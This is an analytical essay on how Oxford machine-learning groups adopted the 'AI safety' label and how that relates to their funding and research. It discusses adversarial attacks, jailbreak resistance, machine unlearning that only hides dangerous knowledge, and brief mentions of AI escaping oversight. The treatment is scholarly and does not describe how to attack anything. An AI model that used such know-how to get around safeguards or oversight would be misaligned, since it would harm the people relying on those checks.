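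The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* of LLMs describes the proposed remedy as regularisation, a penalty that keeps the search among "reachable" states. In symbols, a simple version would be

$$\max_{\delta}\big[L(h+\delta)-\lambda\,d(h+\delta,R)\big]$$

Here *R* is the set of states that real prompts can produce, *d* is the distance to the nearest of them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, the search would stay near the line of possible states but could move far along it, to (3, 6) and beyond. Nobody can list *R* for a real language model, so success depends on how well Li and Gal can approximate it.

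The grant extended research already under way. Li had worked on adversarial training since finishing a PhD, and Gal had been publishing on attacks and safeguards since joining the government's Taskforce. Their partner on the project, Stephen Casper of MIT, had already written *Deep Ignorance* with Gal.

### Which came first

| Researcher | Early use of "AI safety", or warning about its older concerns | First published money from a philanthropist concerned about AI risk |
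|---|---|---|
| Gal | Between September 2016 and mid-2017 | 2019 for a student, 2026 for the group |
| Kwiatkowska | Between October 2016 and the end of 2017 | 2020, for the student she shared with Gal |
| Osborne | 2022 | None listed |
| Torr | October 2023 | About 2026 |

Wherever the table shows money, the words came first, and for Gal's group the gap was about nine years.

Published grant lists are incomplete, and an early grant missing from them could change this picture. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed twelve grants to the University of Oxford, with more money for malaria than for AI. None of the grant titles mentions Gal, Torr, Kwiatkowska or Osborne, but such titles rarely include names. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — LLM Research Replication* records that one of the AI grants went to Jakob Foerster, an Oxford machine learning professor outside these four groups,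 to test whether language models can replicate scientific papers. Some money also goes through intermediaries, and small gifts may never appear on a public list.

Researchers may also adopt a funder's words when they apply for a grant, long before they receive any money, and failed applications usually leave no public record. This is a serious possibility in Gal's case because of FLI's 2015 grant round. One winner, the American computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, proposed that an AI system should recognise situations its designers had not foreseen, act cautiously and "turn to humans for help". Gal recommended much the same thing in his thesis a year later. Anyone following the field could have seen that a donor would fund research on uncertainty and call it AI safety.

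The sums available were still small, though. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compiles 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's total spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Spending rose to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. The thesis would also have been an odd way to seek money from these donors. Open Philanthropy wanted people to think about changes as large as the industrial revolution, while Gal wrote about medical scans, cars and trading systems. His next large award came from the government.

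The suspicion is more plausible for later uses of the label. The Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community invites professors to apply for membership if they want "free funding for grad students or postdocs working on AI existential safety". Torr and Osborne are members. Members' profiles include an answer to the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", so a professor may have to describe existing research in the funder's terms before any student receives money.

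Maike Osborne of the University of Oxford replied that AI was "a real existential threat" and proposed using Bayesian inference to track how quickly AI systems are improving. She had told a committee of MPs in 2023 that a similar scenario was realistic, with no grant at stake, so she probably held this belief before the invitation. The invitation may still have affected which parts of her work she presented as existential safety.

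University press offices have their own reasons to use the term "AI safety". In *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*, the University of Oxford reports two awards to Bibi. One funds work with a Saudi university on the safety of AI agents. The other gives Oxford €582,000 from the European Union for a project, also involving Torr, that mainly uses AI to defend infrastructure against hackers.

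### Money and the culture of AI safety

Donors might also change a research group without funding it, by paying for the community around it. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk and the distant future have formed an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together, and its members carry its ideas into universities, companies and government. Ahmed and colleagues think large donations, such as those from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund in 2022, helped it expand.

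If they are right, comparing the dates of grants with the dates when researchers began using the AI safety label misses part of donors' influence. Open Philanthropy planned to bring its fellows together once or twice a year, and FHI gave its scholars desks among its staff. A student could pick up the community's vocabulary in either setting and take it back to a supervisor who had received no grant.

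But an interview with Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, suggests that researchers can accept a grant without adopting the funder's ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used FTX money to free themselves from teaching and regarded it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". Ahmed complained that they had not asked what ideological project lay behind the money.

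*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) disputes the close association between AI safety and existential risk. This review of mainly peer-reviewed papers found research on a wide range of risks throughout the life of an AI system, and proposed treating AI safety as part of the safety of technology in general. Ahmed and colleagues instead chose places where the community is easiest to see, and said that they would not explore parallel communities in depth. The papers in the review show what researchers studied, but seldom why they chose a particular name for it.

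At Oxford, Ahmed and colleagues' account fits students with links to FHI, such as Brauner and Mindermann, better than it fits the professors. Gal's thesis looks more like the literature in the review, because its section on AI safety is about ordinary technology failing in dangerous places.

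## 2024 to 2026: how the groups describe themselves, and whether the work changed

The Torr Vision Group was the last of the four machine learning groups to adopt the term "AI safety", and it now features the term most prominently. Its home page opens with "TVG is working on AI Safety and AI for Science". The group says it became interested in safe and reliable deployment as its advances moved from theory into use. In one of its safety projects, it is working with the BBC to build tools that look for deepfakes and factual errors in news.

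Other sources describe Torr differently. His departmental page at the University of Oxford emphasises mathematical theory and doesn't mention safety. His biography at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doesn't mention it either, and covers his vision prizes and the companies he has founded or advised. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced a paper in *Science* on the risks of AI, it listed Torr among experts in "AI vision", separately from "several researchers in AI safety".

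Gal's descriptions changed in the opposite direction. An older personal page on the University of Oxford's website, whose latest news item is from October 2018, lists AI safety first among seven applications of his work. OATML's current page lists "technical AI safety" eighth of ten, after finance and robotics. The order may mean little, but the newer list of his fields also adds "adversarial machine learning" and "ML and security". As Gal published more about attacks, he apparently described some of that work as security. OATML's home page lists medicine, astronomy and autonomous driving as its applications, and Oxford's space research site describes him as working on machine learning for space.

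Kwiatkowska's biographies use the words "safety" and "AI" but not the phrase "AI safety", and "safety" has kept its meaning from verification throughout. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* says she works on "safety and robustness for machine learning and AI", and the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* has a similar phrase about automated decisions. Her own departmental page, also titled *Marta Kwiatkowska*, describes her research as modelling and verifying complex systems and doesn't mention AI. An older University of Oxford page on her research promised "strong safety guarantees" for self-driving cars and care robots.

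Osborne uses the strongest language of the four, but only for some readers. In her profile for the Future of Life Institute, she writes that she has a duty to address the existential threat from AI. By April 2024 she had joined the institute's AI Existential Safety Community, whose list did not yet include Torr. In December 2025 her Oxford Martin School page, *Professor Michael Osborne*, still described her as an expert in "machine intelligence in sympathy with societal needs", and Exeter College, where she is a fellow, uses nearly the same phrase.

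Some researchers prefer "trustworthy" or "responsible", though at Oxford these words do not mark opposing camps. Xiaowei Huang, first author of the 2016 verification paper from Kwiatkowska's group, founded a laboratory for "Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems", according to the University of Liverpool, but he also describes his aim as making AI "certifiably safe". Two of Torr's papers from about 2024 have "responsible" in the title. The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'AI safety'*, a directory for journalists, also lists Fazl Barez under "Responsible innovation".

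### Materials, landslides and an AI historian

Much of the groups' current work is not about safety in any of these senses. Shreshth Malik, Gal and others presented MADE, a set of test environments for discovering new materials, at a major machine learning conference in 2026. A program proposes a material, a simulation calculates its energy, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. The goal is to find stable compounds, which would not lower their energy by separating into other substances, in a limited number of tries.

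In a simple case, two elements each have energy 0, and a known compound made of equal parts of both has energy −1. Mixing the compound with the first element so that the second makes up a quarter of the total gives an energy of −0.5. A new material with the same proportions is stable only if its energy is lower than that, so it would be stable at −0.6 but not at −0.4. Choosing which material to test next is a form of active learning, so the group's work on uncertainty is useful here even though no one's safety is at stake.

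In October 2026, OATML listed a paper on forecasting the effects of landslides in Nepal. The Torr Vision Group had launched its AI historian, Chronos, that July. It also wants to build "AI Scientists" that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise theories with little human supervision. In describing this goal, the group mentions safety only in connection with drug discovery, where it means avoiding toxic compounds.

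This second field is in tension with the first. An AI that can do research unaided is a large gain in capability. In the same profile, Osborne names AI that speeds up AI research as a danger, because progress could become too fast for people to oversee. A system that discovers battery materials need not speed up AI research, but the Torr Vision Group wants an AI scientist that works in any field, which would include AI research.

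### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge or behaviour. Most research on it has been about privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, but deleting a database record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) considered whether the technique could also remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon. They concluded that it could help, but could not control a model's capabilities on its own.

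One common method reverses ordinary training. Training raises the probability that a model gives to the examples it sees, and unlearning lowers the probability of the examples in a "forget" set *F*. To protect everything else, the method penalises changes in the model's answers on a "retain" set *R*. If *M* is the original model and *M*′ the altered one, the aim is

$$\max_{M'}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[-\log M'(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,M'(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

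where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering the probability of a forbidden answer from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the first term from 0.69 to 4.6. The term has no upper limit, so a program that pursues it too hard can wreck the model. And a model that no longer produces one forbidden sentence may still give the same information in other words.

The dog website shows how the privacy problem differs from the safety problem. If a customer withdraws one photograph of a poodle, the owner knows exactly which photograph's influence to remove. The site should still recognise poodles, and the owner could check it against a classifier trained without that photograph. The safety problem is more like making the site unable to recognise poodles while it still identifies every other curly-haired breed. Nobody can list all the photographs that helped it recognise poodles, because the classifier also learned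 about curls and long muzzles from pictures of other breeds.

Dual-use knowledge, which people can apply for good or ill, raises further difficulties. Someone defending a computer network needs the same details of its weaknesses as an attacker, so whether the knowledge is dangerous depends on who is asking. A model might also rebuild a deleted attack method from basic programming knowledge that nobody would want to remove. Removing the details can even make a model less safe, because without information about a security flaw, it may leave that flaw in code it writes.

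Barez and colleagues also warned that many unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than erase it, since further training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text can bring it back. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, resists this recovery better, but choosing what to remove is just as hard.

Gal and Torr are both named on the unlearning paper, but this is little evidence of what their own research was about. Barez led the work and wrote most of the text. The statement of contributions credits Gal with feedback and advice and does not mention Torr. But before this paper, which applied unlearning to weapons and cyberattacks, Torr had already co-written two papers on the technique, neither with "safety" in its title. One, from 2022, was about testing unlearning with attacks, and the other, from 2024, was about removing the effects of bad training data.

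### Relabelling or new research

The researchers may have relabelled their existing work as AI safety, or they may have taken up new problems. If they mainly relabelled it, the word "safety" should have spread through the titles of their papers faster than the subjects changed.

The table below gives a rough count of titles from the Torr Vision Group's publication list, which ends in 2024. It compares all the titles dated 2021 (the earlier group) with those at the top of the list, which are dated 2024 or undated (the later group). A title counts if it meets the rule in the first column, except that "adversarial" does not count in "generative adversarial networks", which are programs that make images.

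| Rule | 2021 (34 titles) | About 2024 (23 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "safe" or "safety" | 0 | 1 |
| Contains "language model" or "LLM" | 0 | 10 |
| Contains "attack", "backdoor", "robust" or a word with "adversar-", "certif-" or "poison" | 1 | 7 |

The subjects of the papers changed far more than the label. The count leaves out two verification papers from 2021 whose titles mention only a "convex barrier", but including them would raise the earlier figure to only three. Six of the 33 titles grouped under 2022 also meet the last rule, so the growth in work on attacks and robustness began before ChatGPT. *Latent Guard*, a paper on text-to-image generators, is the only one with "safety" in its title.

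Gal's titles show much the same thing. Of the 18 papers on OATML's list of his work, from the top down to *AgentHarm*, seven are about attacks, misuse or safeguards, but only two have "safety" in the title. One of those two is the women's health study, which is about wrong medical answers and doesn't involve an attacker. Titles are a limited test because machine learning researchers usually name a method or a problem in them rather than a field, so a group could relabel itself on its website without changing how it titles papers.

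Methods changed less than subjects. In October 2022 Torr's group received an Amazon award for its work on randomised smoothing, according to the Torr Vision Group's *News*. This technique makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and *p* is more than half, then no alteration smaller than

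$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. A program can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. But it requires no calculation inside the network, so it works on networks that are too large for branch and bound. The group now wants to offer guarantees for language models, where its choice of method is new but its aim is not.

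In his thesis, Gal placed active learning "beside AI safety". In 2024 he and others at Oxford used it for preference modelling, in which a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so the program picks the pairs it would learn most from. The researchers found that using a simple estimate of epistemic uncertainty to choose pairs led to redundant choices, so they designed a method to avoid this. Work on human preferences is close to alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend, but the paper's title doesn't mention safety.

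Osborne's new Bayesian Governance Lab also applies familiar mathematics to a new subject. She objects to judging AI systems by single scores on fixed tests. For example, a model that fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task scores 0%, but someone who began with no opinion about its success rate should still think there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 13%. In her profile, Osborne adds that any claim about a model's safety should state when it expires, because developers keep updating their models. A company's promise to stop if its model becomes dangerous is only as reliable as the monitoring that would detect the danger. She traces this work to methods she was already using, such as choosing the most informative measurement to make next.

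Some of the collaborators are new. Torr's recent co-authors on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, include Barez and David Krueger, who had joined the government's Taskforce at the same time as Gal. In October 2024, Gal and Osborne spoke at an Oxford event on technical AI governance with Robert Trager and Ben Bucknall, who both became co-authors of the unlearning paper. But AI safety did not bring Gal and Torr together. They had already co-written a paper on adapting models to unfamiliar data, published in 2022, which did not have "safety" in its title.

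The harms the groups consider have changed most. In 2017 Torr and his co-authors worried about networks that misinterpreted street scenes. Torr has since signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, first published in May 2023, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But when the paper in *Science* appeared in 2024, he told the University of Oxford that one of the biggest immediate risks was that governments and companies would use AI to control society. He warned of "some Orwellian future", which could happen without a machine escaping human control.

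The evidence therefore supports a different conclusion about each researcher. Gal adopted the AI safety label before he changed his research, which later came to include people who want harmful help. Torr's group began working on language models and adopted the label at about the same time. Kwiatkowska changed the kind of system she verifies but not what she means by safety. Osborne has done the most to apply existing methods to existential risk.

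### Whether robustness and calibration count as safety

Researchers outside Oxford disagree about whether work on uncertainty and robustness was AI safety all along. If it was, relabelling it was accurate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed reserving the term "AI safety" for research whose goals can be measured separately from general progress in AI. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. They list several causes, including researchers describing their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers.

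To find out which safety tests merely track capability, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to spread the models as widely as possible. Then they ranked the models by this sum and compared that ranking with the one from each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on a standard set of photographs instead.

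Calibration gave opposite results depending on the measure. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, can be split into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *a<sub>c</sub>* is how often answers with that confidence are right. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another model always reports 85% and is right 95% of the time. Its confidence is off by ten points, yet its Brier score is about 0.06, which is much better because it makes fewer mistakes.

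| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | Confidence against actual accuracy | 20.1% for language, 15.2% for images |
| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy together | 95.5% for language, 98.5% for images |
| ANLI | Fixed questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
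| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to get harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | Resistance to small pixel changes computed to cause errors | −41.8% |

A fixed set of difficult examples thus mostly tested capability, whereas resistance to deliberate attacks tended to be slightly worse in more capable models. The last row comes from 63 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, and the result fits the trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness in the verification competitions.

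By this standard, much of Oxford's older work qualifies as safety research. Projected gradient descent is closely related to the attacks that Arnab, Miksik and Torr used on segmentation networks, and calibration is a central concern of Bayesian deep learning. Accuracy on unfamiliar photographs does not qualify, although Amodei and colleagues had included good performance under distribution shift among their safety problems. Ren and colleagues did not test the other half of that problem, recognising that an input is unfamiliar, as with the cat on the dog website. They also did not test semantic entropy. Its scores hardly varied with model size in the 2024 study, which suggests that it measures something other than capability, but six models are too few to confirm this.

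In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defined the field much more broadly. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers cited in or citing 11 influential works, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group covered noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest covered undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction, along with a few papers on superintelligence. They also traced formal verification of AI to the older practice of verifying software and hardware, and Kwiatkowska came to AI verification from that practice.

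Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find work on robustness. They excluded papers that did not state a clear need for safe AI, which partly addresses this problem, but they still had to judge each paper's motivation. They also acknowledge that their method missed most preprints and all the discussion on web forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

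Their best reply to Ren and colleagues is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A more accurate scanner harms fewer patients, whether or not a safety team improved it. Similarly, greater reliability makes aircraft more useful, but it is still a safety improvement.

Ren and colleagues can answer that companies will pursue such improvements anyway, so people who want to reduce risk should work on what would otherwise be neglected. Capability also brings dangers, since they found that more capable models tended to know more that could help an attacker make biological weapons. On a test in which a higher score means less of this knowledge, scores had a correlation of −87.5% with capability.

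This reply is persuasive as advice about where to spend the next grant, but less so as a definition. Under it, work on a problem would stop counting as safety research once larger models began to solve the problem, even if people were still being hurt. The wider definition can also mislead readers. Someone who sees "AI safety" on the Torr Vision Group's home page may think of machines escaping human control, but the projects described there are about deepfakes, harmful content and hijacked agents.
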